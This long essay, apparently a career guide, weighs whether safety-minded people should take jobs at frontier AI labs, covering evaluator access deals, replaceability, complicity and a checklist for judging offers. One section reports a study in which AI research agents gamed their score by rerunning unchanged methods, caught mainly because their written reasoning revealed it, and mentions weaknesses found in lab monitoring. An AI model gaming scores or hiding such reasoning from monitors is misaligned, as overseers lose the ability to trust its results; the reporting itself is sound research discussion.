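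The limits on talking to staff may be the worst part of the deal. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That could deter the employees an assessor most needs to hear from. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

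thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that a lab might want to buy has another reason not to embarrass it.

The most promising term is that the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full reports and can speak to the assessors directly. A worrying result could then reach people with the power to block a release, even if the public never sees the evidence. It isn't clear from press reports who could end an agreement early, but most of the work is short, so OpenAI could decline to renew.

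### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's terms are much better for the evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six METR researchers Anthropic took in after Dario Amodei's September promise have company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

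METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

On 5 November, soon after the arrangement began, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds better AI by itself. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so the report must have been inconvenient for the company. Its publication is early evidence that METR can use its right to publish in practice.

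But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't see much of a company with 5,300 employees. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

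### Who else employs safety researchers?

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests frontier models and does its own research. In 2025 most of its advertised salaries were between £65,000 and £145,000, well below OpenAI's $295,000 minimum for a biological and chemical risk researcher. The institute often sees models before the public does, but not always in their final form. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards before the model's release. The public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

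The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the Commerce Department. OpenAI says that in 2025 it gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that CAISI later looked for security holes in the released version. A job there might appeal to someone who wants to work on security without joining a company.

METR and Apollo offer the outside jobs closest to lab work. Each is placing six people inside a lab, so such positions are very few. Redwood and Palisade do technical research. The founding framework of AVERI, Miles Brundage's non-profit, had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance for lab audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The most demanding level involves continuous checks that should work even if somebody tries to deceive the auditor.

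Universities give researchers more freedom over what they study and publish, but much less computing power and usually no access to unreleased models. Think tanks and legal groups have less need for computing power or model access. Once Politico had published Anthropic's draft bill, Charlie Bullock of LawAI and Nathan Calvin of Encode could analyse it in detail and criticise it without asking Anthropic first.

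Outsiders can sometimes do without deeper access if they design a test well. MINT Research describes a method for testing a Google model without showing Google the questions, which lets an evaluator keep dangerous biological questions confidential and prevents engineers from training the model on them.

### Whom do outsiders depend on?

Outside employers have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire to examine it. METR and Transluce don't charge, but a lab that provides computing credits and access can withdraw them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about getting worse terms next time, even if nobody threatens it.

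Donations can create a less obvious conflict of interest. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, and some of the proceeds may go to organisations that study AI safety. The budget of a non-profit that relies on those gifts would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Its researchers could own no lab equity and still work for an employer with a stake in Anthropic's success.

Government institutes depend on politicians. In October 2025, Shakeel Hashim's *A deal not worth making* in Transformer was still calling for Congress to formally authorise CAISI. An agency without its own law is easier to redirect or close, and CAISI answers to a president who has rejected even a slowdown. Transformer also reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed more non-profits than people had realised. Even an unsuccessful legal demand can take up a lot of a small organisation's time and money.

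Labs also have reasons for caution. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Evaluators may also have worked for a lab before or want to work for one later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

These pressures mostly affect the organisation, whereas a lab employee may have her own savings at stake. A professor with no lab funding avoids most of them, but she also sees much less of what happens inside the labs.

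### Where is the inside advantage largest?

Working inside a lab is a very large advantage for information security, because only a lab can control who reaches its model weights. The advantage is also large for work on training methods for the newest models and on monitoring a lab's own agents. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI itself had to fix them, and the two organisations could not say whether the fixes worked. Internal governance work also benefits greatly from being inside, because staff have to be present when executives decide on a release.

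Testing for dangerous capabilities depends more on the terms of access. An outsider with the final model, a version without safeguards, and enough time can do nearly as well as a lab employee, and people may trust her results more. If she gets only a few days with an early version, the lab's own testers have a clear advantage.

Working inside a lab offers only a small advantage for much interpretability research and for early work on detecting deception, because researchers can develop their methods on open models. They eventually need a lab's help to test those methods on its newest systems. By then they may have something the lab wants, as Apollo did, and can ask for access without taking a job.

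For some work, being inside a lab is a disadvantage. A lab employee may see more evidence that her company has broken a promise or made misleading safety claims, but the company can restrict what she publishes, and outsiders have good reason to wonder what she left out. Someone who wants governments to have the power to stop a dangerous model should probably argue for it from outside, where no lab executive can tell her to support a weaker bill.

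## Does it matter who takes the job?

Even if some safety work has to happen inside a lab, it may not matter much which applicant does it. People often bring up this idea, called replaceability, when they discuss lab jobs. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains it with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had gone into banking, another surgeon would probably have done most of those operations, so her becoming a surgeon saves fewer than 100 lives.

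If an engineer can excuse work that he suspects makes AI more dangerous by saying the lab would otherwise hire someone else, then a safety researcher at the same lab has to accept that someone else would have done her good work too. Anyone who counts the good but ignores the harm has to explain why the next candidate would be just as good at building models but worse at making them safe.

80,000 Hours saw people make both mistakes, ignoring either the harm or the good they would do in a job, and apologised for being slow to correct them. Early on, it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. But replaceability means only that someone's true impact is smaller than it looks. It may not be much smaller, and someone in a very harmful job would still do a lot of harm even if their true impact were half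 what it seems.

In its review of lab jobs, 80,000 Hours gives little weight to replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job anyway, partly because it thinks this is usually too hard to model. Hiring rounds are imperfect, but an offer is still a reason to think that the applicant would do the work better than the next person in line, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so one more good employee probably increases the total work labs get done. Safety jobs can be especially hard to fill because they often need years of experience and a detailed understanding of the risks.

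These are good reasons not to dismiss the harm a job does, but weaker reasons for a safety researcher to think she is needed. An offer shows that the lab ranked her first, but not how far behind the second candidate was. The lab may also have ranked candidates partly on how easy they would be to work with, and a more awkward person might have reduced risk more. The gap between the top two candidates is probably smallest at Anthropic, where many people worried about AI risk want to work. Joe Carlsmith considered the objection that Anthropic already takes too much of the field's safety talent, and accepted that his joining would make this worse.

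### Better me than someone careless?

Some engineers argue that if they refuse a job, the lab will give it to someone who cares less about safety. Joe Rogero, who advises engineers to stay out of the labs altogether, thinks this argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The engineer is no better at the technical work than the person the lab would otherwise hire, so he doesn't speed up AI progress.
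2. He would make the lab noticeably safer.
3. He couldn't do more good outside, for example because there is no hope of changing government policy.

Rogero concedes the first assumption may be true, but he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job. He doubts the second because he thinks few safety efforts at the labs are promising. He considers the third simply wrong, because many policymakers are privately worried, most Americans support regulation, and a crisis can change politics quickly. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack supports his point about crises, although Congress still hasn't passed a major AI safety law.

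The first two assumptions also conflict. An engineer in a capabilities job would make the lab safer mainly by persuading colleagues, and 80,000 Hours points out that people take criticism far more seriously when it comes from a high performer. So he has to be good enough at building models for people to listen to him, but not so good that he speeds the lab up. A safety researcher has less of this problem, because she reduces risk by being good at her job.

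### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a safety researcher has one offer from a lab and another from a non-profit. She measures everything in points, where each point is the same small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. The gain from choosing the lab is

$$G = (s - s') - a - l - o$$

Here $s$ is what she would contribute to safety at the lab, and $s'$ is what the next candidate would contribute in her place. Compared with that candidate, she causes extra acceleration $a$ and lends the company extra legitimacy $l$. The net value of her best outside job is $o$. For a fair comparison, she should also subtract from $o$ what the non-profit's next candidate would have done.

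All the numbers are invented. Let $s = 10$, $a = 1$, $l = 1$ and $o = 4$.

| Next candidate's contribution ($s'$) | Calculation | Gain from taking the lab job |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 − 3 − 1 − 1 − 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 10 − 4 − 1 − 1 − 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 − 9 − 1 − 1 − 4 | −5 |

The researcher and the work she would do are equally good in every row, but she should take the lab job only if she is more than six points better than the next candidate. If the next candidate would contribute 9, she would do more good at the non-profit, even if she could have a distinguished career at the lab. If she had no useful outside option, she would need a lead of only two points.

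The possibility that the lab would hire nobody also matters. Suppose the next candidate would contribute 5, which makes the gain −1. If there is a 30% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, the expected value of $s'$ falls to 3.5 and the gain becomes +0.5. (This slightly flatters the lab job, because an empty post wouldn't accelerate anything either, so $a$ should go up a little.)

Nobody can measure $s'$, because the next candidate never does the job. The hiring manager may have an opinion, but he also wants the researcher to say yes. She can still ask what the lab would do if she declined, as 80,000 Hours suggests, and she would learn something from an answer such as "we'd leave it open until spring". The acceleration is hardly easier to measure. Even in hindsight, Christiano and his critic disagreed about whether RLHF had accelerated AI by days or weeks. Legitimacy is harder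 still to measure because it has no obvious unit.

Her estimate of her own contribution is also a forecast, and it is probably too high. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* warns that when the benefits of a plan look unusually large, the estimate is usually too optimistic. If she would contribute 8 points instead of 10, the +1 in the table becomes −1. Because such a small change reverses the result, the total can't settle her decision, but she can use it to see which fact is most worth finding out.

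The formula also leaves out what the next candidate does if she doesn't get the job. Someone who would have contributed 9 points at the lab is very able. If she goes to a government institute and does work worth a net 6 points there, the −5 becomes +1. If a capabilities team hires her instead, the total gets worse. She may also take the job at the non-profit. The two researchers would then have swapped places, and the total would depend on which of them is better suited to which job. The formula omits career capital too, along with any change in the researcher's own views after a few years among lab employees.

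### Is it wrong to work for a harmful company?

Even if the total is positive, many people would still say that nobody should take part in a serious wrong, including one that would happen anyway. 80,000 Hours observes that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it's still wrong to shoot the victim first. Its guide to harmful jobs therefore advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for a greater good. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers cited in the guide, fewer than a quarter accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter, so most of them would probably want to know more than whether $G$ is above zero.

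The guide allows exceptions. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, but he used the money to protect 1,200 Jewish workers and deliberately kept production inefficient. As a rough rule, 80,000 Hours thinks benefits about 100 times larger than the harm can justify a job that would otherwise be wrong, though people's thresholds range from 10 to 1,000 times. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times larger may be enough. 80,000 Hours also considers whether the people made worse off have agreed to it, and whether the job exploits anyone.

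In the first row of the table, the researcher adds 7 points of safety and does 2 points of harm, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. She doesn't need the acceleration or the legitimacy to do her research, so they are side effects, and 3.5 falls within the lower range. But the rest of the world hasn't consented to AI arriving sooner, and the guide treats missing consent as a reason to refuse.

I find this objection less damning than it sounds, because the people who bear the extra risk also benefit from the research. Killing one patient to give his organs to five others sacrifices him for them, whereas a safety researcher whose estimates are right leaves the same people safer overall. She is more like a doctor who must give an unconscious patient a drug with side effects. The comparison fails if she is wrong about the benefits, and her judgment may be biased because her salary depends on her believing in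 them.

Some jobs also make a person more complicit than others. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model does little to help the company build the next one. An evaluator whose approval lets the company release a dangerous model is more directly involved in any harm it causes, even if she first argued for better safeguards.

### George the chemist

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man called George who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells the story. George is in poor health and has small children, and his wife has to work, which puts the family under strain. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man replies that the research will go ahead whether or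 not George joins, and that the other candidate has no scruples and would pursue it with much more zeal.

A utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, would tell George to accept the job. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises Williams's two objections. The first is that utilitarianism makes George responsible for too much, including what the other chemist does. The second, which Williams emphasised more, is that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. George would have to give up a conviction he has built his life around because the other chemist happens to be keen on weapons.

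A capabilities engineer who hates the AI race but joins it to keep out someone worse is in much the same position as George. He would spend his working life on a project he thinks should not exist. There is nearly always someone worse, so a person who accepts this reasoning once will find it hard to say which jobs he would refuse.

A safety researcher is less like George, because she would be doing work she believes in. If the laboratory had asked George to design filters to stop its poisons from leaking, he could have opposed chemical weapons and still wanted the filters to work. Developing an antidote would have given him more to worry about, because an army may be more willing to use a poison when its own soldiers are protected. Some alignment research resembles the antidote, because it makes a model easier to sell as well as safer.

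Williams's case doesn't show that George would do more good by refusing, and someone who thinks human extinction is possible may feel that his integrity matters little by comparison. But even a utilitarian should give integrity some weight, because a person who can do a job only by suppressing her beliefs is unlikely to do it well for long.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic does more good than harm, but he says his decision to join didn't depend on that. To a first approximation, he expects an employee to strengthen whatever her institution is already doing, so she would do harm at a harmful one. But her own work may have the opposite effect. He knows several people who work on AI safety at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic, and he thinks they are both doing good and acting rightly.

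Carlsmith must be right that a bad company can contain a good job, as the example of the security engineer shows. But he is open about relying on intuition for the moral part of his argument, and the people he names at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger, are experienced safety researchers. A new graduate can't assume that what is true of Hubinger is true of her. Carlsmith also doesn't claim that a good role removes all responsibility, and he thinks everyone who joins Anthropic should face the fact that the company may play an important part in human extinction.

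### What if everyone refused?

One engineer's refusal to join hardly affects a lab. If everyone who feared the technology refused, the labs might find it much harder to hire, and governments would probably notice. But each person who considers only her own effect will conclude that refusing is pointless, and so they may all join. She might do better to ask what rule she would want everyone in her position to follow. Carlsmith mentions decision theories that support this. Under them, a person should consider that others who reason like her will probably make the same decision. Worried AI researchers have often read the same essays and talked to the same friends, so the idea that they reason alike is less far-fetched than it would be for most professions.

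The people most likely to join a collective refusal to work at the labs are the ones who care most about safety. A rough estimate from early 2026 put safety staff at about 3% of the workforce at four leading labs. If all of them had quit, the labs would have lost most of the people who test the models but kept nearly everyone who builds them. A boycott by the researchers who train the largest models would hurt the labs far more and the world far less. So collective refusal seems to me a good argument against taking capabilities jobs, but a fairly poor one against taking most safety jobs.

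Safety researchers could still turn down only the most careless labs and tell them why. That would give those labs a reason to improve, and Amodei says rivals do respond when candidates explain their choices this way. Well-known people should be especially careful about which offers they accept. 80,000 Hours points out that when someone takes a questionable job, particularly someone with a large audience, it becomes more acceptable for others to take one, and they may not use the position for good. Carlsmith published his reservations about Anthropic partly so that nobody would mistake his joining for a full endorsement.

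### What if the next candidate is an AI?

Labs may soon be able to replace some safety researchers with their own models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study that involved Anthropic staff, tested whether copies of Claude could do part of the job. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering the user and leaking private information. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

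For each test, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the training had closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new result} - \text{old result}}{1 - \text{old result}}$$

A model whose score rose from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests of the same behaviour with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing a single test. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

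The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The methods also worked on a test the agents didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years' experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They did no better starting from a human's idea than from their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

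The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Only the agents could test their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the model's score and left its other abilities intact. The humans might well have fixed that if they could have run their methods even once.

Another experiment came closer to what a lab needs. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the score came from the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet had been trying to improve, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.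 Such gains also may not carry over to production training. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), agents recovered 97% of the performance lost when a weak model teaches a stronger one, against 23% for two human researchers. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it made no statistically significant difference.

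Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a winning method. The monitor could often spot cheating because Opus 4.8 tended to reveal it in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

All of this depended on tests that people had already built. Much alignment research has no such test, so someone has to judge whether an argument or experiment is convincing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that when this kind of research is automated, it could look persuasive and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A lab would then trust a dangerous model, even if no AI had tried to sabotage the work.

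So one more human researcher probably adds less if her main skill is thinking of ways to fix failures that others have already measured. In the formula, $s'$ is now partly what a lab can get from agents for a few dollars an hour. She also has less reason to join a lab to do this work, because the agents trained small open models and their code is public.

She is probably worth more if she can find a failure that nobody has a test for, or build a test that a model can't recognise or cheat. One test can now guide hundreds of automated experiments, and can mislead all of them if it is bad. Anthropic suggested in April that the main bottleneck could move from thinking of ideas to evaluating them. Chen and colleagues add that the hardest failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes them slow to study, while progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Someone who could shorten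 those experiments would help alignment research keep up with capabilities.

It is unclear how long this advantage will last. People chose all ten behaviours and set the rules for the tests, so the study can't show whether agents could have made those choices.

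## How should a job seeker judge a particular offer?

Someone with an offer from a lab will get conflicting advice, even from people who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. Joe Rogero's advice to every software engineer who asks is to say no. 80,000 Hours thinks some lab jobs are among the best ways to reduce the risk and others could do a lot of harm. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that joining a lab simply because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan.

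80,000 Hours' advice on working at AI labs has become more cautious. In 2023, its review *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed among the advantages that many roles could reduce risk and that an employee might shape the lab's approach to governance. 80,000 Hours revised the review in August 2024 because events had made it more worried about the companies. It changed "many roles" to "some roles", removed the point about governance, and added that the hope of changing a lab's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

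While preparing the 2023 review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full. One wrote that nobody has a plan for stopping advanced AI from destroying the world, and that it would be better not to work at all than to contribute. Another thought people worry too much about speeding up capabilities, since one engineer's effect is usually small and easy to outweigh. A third would accept capabilities work at a large lab if the employee made rival labs trust one another noticeably more, though it is hard to see how she could tell whether she had.

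These experts were answering a question about capabilities jobs, so they may disagree less about safety jobs. One of them called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up the friendlier labs, but still thought some teams at heavily criticised companies do helpful work. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks a person may join a lab to do safety work she has checked is real, but shouldn't build stronger models to gain experience or influence. Rogero advises against safety jobs as well as capabilities jobs.

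### The argument over the job board

In 2024, a writer known as Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board. He cited the computing power that OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and the agreements that had stopped former staff from criticising the company. He accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and detailed knowledge of the company, and a public job board can't select for either. Another critic questioned whether the listing helped anyone, since people likely to do important safety work had surely heard of OpenAI already.

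The board's manager replied that listing a job doesn't endorse the company. After that spring's news, the board had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The manager kept the security jobs because protecting models from theft is useful even at a reckless company.

Raemon and the manager also disagreed about how to recognise direct safety work. OpenAI was advertising for an alignment researcher who wanted to "push the frontiers" of what language models could do, and Raemon guessed there was a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities job. The manager relied on OpenAI's description of the team and doubted that it was a plain lie. Raemon had the better argument, since OpenAI had already broken a public promise to its best-known alignment team. But the manager also said it would count against listing a team if it published no relevant safety research for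 about a year or weakened its stated safety goal, and an applicant can check both.

80,000 Hours later reworded the disclaimers on its job board. In late August 2026, the board listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security, and it still included OpenAI. Some jobs are listed mainly because they build career capital, and readers can't easily tell which. One critic considered this problem mostly solved in 2023 but wrote in August 2026 that the board looked misleading again. The board is a good place to find vacancies, but applicants still have to judge each job themselves.

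### Whom to ask

The seven steps below start with questions that can rule out a job quickly. The hiring manager can answer many of them. But 80,000 Hours warns that while most lab staff are honest about the good their work does, companies select people who believe in the company's decisions. An applicant should therefore also speak to someone on another team and to at least two people who have left.

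For writing to strangers at a lab, Nanda suggests choosing people who joined a team recently or first authors on its papers, because they have more time than its leaders, and asking something they can answer in a minute. It's worth asking former staff first whether there is anything they can't discuss, because, as OpenAI's old agreements showed, former employees who stay silent may still have complaints.

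### 1. Classify the role by its main effect

The applicant can ask the hiring manager what she would produce in her first six months, who would use it, and what might go wrong without it. A good manager will name a specific failure and a user. For instance, the applicant would build a test for models that hide their mistakes, and the people who approve releases would run it. It's a bad sign if the manager says that everything at the company is about safety, or if the team judges its success by training speed or sales.

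A job that helps the business can still be a safety job. Nanda thinks safety work that doesn't advance capabilities a bit is probably bad safety work, because the aim is to make models do what people want, and customers will pay for that. He asks whether the work advances safety more than it advances general ability.

One of the anonymous experts has a more concrete test. She would avoid work that removes obstacles to artificial general intelligence, even if it was good for her career, unless it clearly helped alignment or the lab took careful precautions with the results. An example is making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. Teaching an existing model to follow instructions is different, because it doesn't give the model a much better understanding of the world.

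### 2. Find out what the team has stopped or changed

An applicant can ask the team's leader when a release, a test or a training run last turned out differently because of the team. The applicant should then ask someone who had to do the extra work this caused. If both describe the same recent case, and the change delayed the company's work or cost it money, the team probably has some influence. A list of published papers doesn't show such influence, and neither does a pause that the company announced only after its models had broken into somebody's systems.

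A safety team's changes to the company needn't be dramatic. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that large companies leave many useful things undone because nobody has the time, so a safety team can achieve a lot without having to overcome opposition. In his experience, whether a company adopts a safety technique depends on how well it works, whether it makes the model worse, what it costs to run and how hard it is to add to the company's software. If a team's leader can explain how its last tool did on all four, the team has probably had something adopted.

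He also gives an example in which nobody had to block a release. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for hacking under DeepMind's safety framework, which made people at the company keen to prepare safeguards before a model reached the dangerous level.

A new team won't have a record. The applicant can ask what its leader changed in a previous job, and how people there reacted.

### 3. Ask who can reassign you

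A lab may move a new safety researcher to capabilities work within a year, since it can reassign even the head of a safety team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team in July 2024 and moved him to work on AI reasoning. His successor gave up the post in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, apparently by choice. CBS News' *OpenAI says it's hiring a head safety executive to mitigate AI risks* reports that OpenAI was advertising for another head of preparedness in December 2025, at $555,000 a year.

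A job seeker can drift away from risk-reducing work even before starting the job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for such jobs try out for other roles.

The applicant should ask her future manager who can change her project without her consent, and how many people on the team have moved to product or training work in the past two years. She should also speak to one of those who moved. It is reassuring if the lab borrows safety staff for a few weeks before a major launch and then sends them back. "Everyone helps out where they're needed" is a worrying answer if nobody can say for how long. She can also ask for the main purpose of the job in writing, which may not bind the company but will make a later change easy to notice.

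### 4. Read the terms

Before accepting, an applicant needs to see the contract, the confidentiality agreement, the publication rules, the equity plan and any agreement the lab asks people to sign when they leave. An employment lawyer whom she pays herself should read them too. The main questions are who can block a paper and for how long, what she may say after leaving, and whether she could lose shares she has already earned if she criticizes the lab.

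After the October firings at OpenAI, job seekers should look closely at a lab's rules on talking to outsiders. One of the three fired researchers, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three said in an open letter that they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Whoever is right, a new employee shouldn't rely on unwritten norms.

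A job seeker should ask which organisations she may talk to, about what, through which channels, and who can approve an exception. In a good policy, the answers are in writing and the company has a deadline for objecting to a publication. If the recruiter says only that the company is reasonable and nobody has had a problem, she should ask again. In its statement on the firings, quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so an applicant there could ask for an example of one it has forgiven.

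### 5. Compare the best outside option

An applicant can't compare a signed offer with a vague idea of working at a non-profit, so she should apply to outside employers at the same time. If the lab gives her two weeks to decide, she can ask for more time.

A job seeker should ask an employer outside the labs which models she could use, who would do the work if she declined, and whether a lab has ever adopted the organisation's research. Ideally, the employer can name a team at a lab and say what it did with the results. An employer who assumes that labs will adopt anything good enough probably hasn't talked to them much. Wiblin reports that Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, counts Redwood Research's work on AI control among the most useful outside research so far. Nanda thinks Redwood and METR do well partly because they talk to lab staff throughout a project instead of waiting until it is finished.

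She can then compare the two jobs, allowing for what the next candidate would do in each, as in the earlier numerical example. If she can't say what she would do at the lab that she couldn't do outside, she should probably choose the outside job.

### 6. Write down what would make you leave

People often lose faith in an employer gradually. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time" before he reached a breaking point, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A new employee who waits until she feels strongly enough may find that her standards have slipped along with the company's. Before her first day, she could write down conditions such as these:

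- The lab moves her to capabilities work for more than three months.
- It blocks a safety finding without giving a reason based on security or trade secrets.
- Her team publishes no relevant safety research for a year.
- Executives release a model that failed a test they had agreed would stop it.

Each condition describes something she could notice on a particular date. "If the company stops being responsible" would be much less useful, because she could always find a reason to wait a little longer.

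A job seeker who lists the conditions under which she would resign doesn't have to leave the day one of them comes true. Wiblin wants lab staff to object loudly when their companies behave badly and only sometimes to quit, and he thinks companies listen partly because they fear losing people. But she should give the company a deadline, such as a month, to put things right. She can also give the list to a friend outside the lab and promise to explain any change to it.

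A job seeker can ask former staff when they first thought of leaving and when they left. If several stayed another year until more of their shares vested, she should expect to be tempted to do the same.

### 7. Arrange money and outside advisers

A list of reasons to resign is little use to a person who can't afford to. If she spends $7,000 a month and wants a year to find other work, she needs $84,000 in savings that she can reach without selling lab shares. Lab salaries make it easy to take on a mortgage that only another lab salary could cover, so the simplest way to stay able to resign is to live on what the best outside job would have paid.

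She may also lose the job without choosing to, as the three OpenAI researchers did. Anyone whose visa depends on the lab should ask an immigration lawyer how long she could stay in the country afterwards.

A job seeker can best judge the money by asking herself, and her partner if she has one, how soon she could resign. She is in a good position if she could do it next month without moving house. She isn't if she would have to wait for her next shares to vest, and she will probably give the same answer next year.

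She also needs people who will tell her when her views are shifting for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours advises against talking only to people who earn money from the company's success. One anonymous expert would not be surprised if someone joined a lab to learn, made friends there and came to think the risk was overblown, without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Nanda says he finds it hard to hold views very different from those of the people around him, and he thinks anyone no better at it probably shouldn't join a lab that cares little about safety. Confidentiality rules will limit what she can tell her advisers, so it helps to choose people who follow the company's public record closely.

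### Is the experience worth having?

Even a job with little direct benefit may teach someone enough to do more good later. 80,000 Hours thinks that for many people a lab offers some of the best career capital in AI safety, because they see how the newest models fail and meet the people who build them. This matters most early in a career, when direct impact is likely to be small. Nanda adds that engineers learn to work in software that hundreds of colleagues are changing at once, which is hard to practise outside a large technology company.

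Rogero used to accept this argument. He now thinks the labs offer little mentoring, and that their hiring standards are so high that anyone they would employ as a machine-learning researcher could already do good research elsewhere. That is persuasive for an experienced researcher, but less so for an engineer who has never worked on a large model. Even she could enter the field without joining a lab, though. Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree, calls a paper a portable credential because people who recognise good research don't much care where the author wrote it.

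Lab experience can also make some later jobs harder to get. A government institute or an independent evaluator may hesitate to hire someone who spent years at a company it examines, especially if she still owns shares in it. Some skills learned at a lab also don't transfer well to a safety organisation. One anonymous expert gives the examples of raising money for a lab and creating excitement about its results.

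Career capital is worth less if the critical period is close. Suppose a researcher can do one unit of useful safety work a year outside a lab. Two years at a lab would make her 50% more productive afterwards. The table compares what she would achieve in total, depending on how many years remain for safety work to make a difference. All the numbers are invented.

| Years left | Outside job throughout | Two years at a lab doing no useful safety work, then outside | Two years at a lab doing half a unit a year, then outside |
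|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

With three years left, she should start useful work at once. Two years of pure training are worthwhile only if more than six years remain, and a lab job half as useful as the outside one is worthwhile only if more than four remain. The table also overstates the value of the lab job, because it leaves out any harm she does there by speeding up AI.

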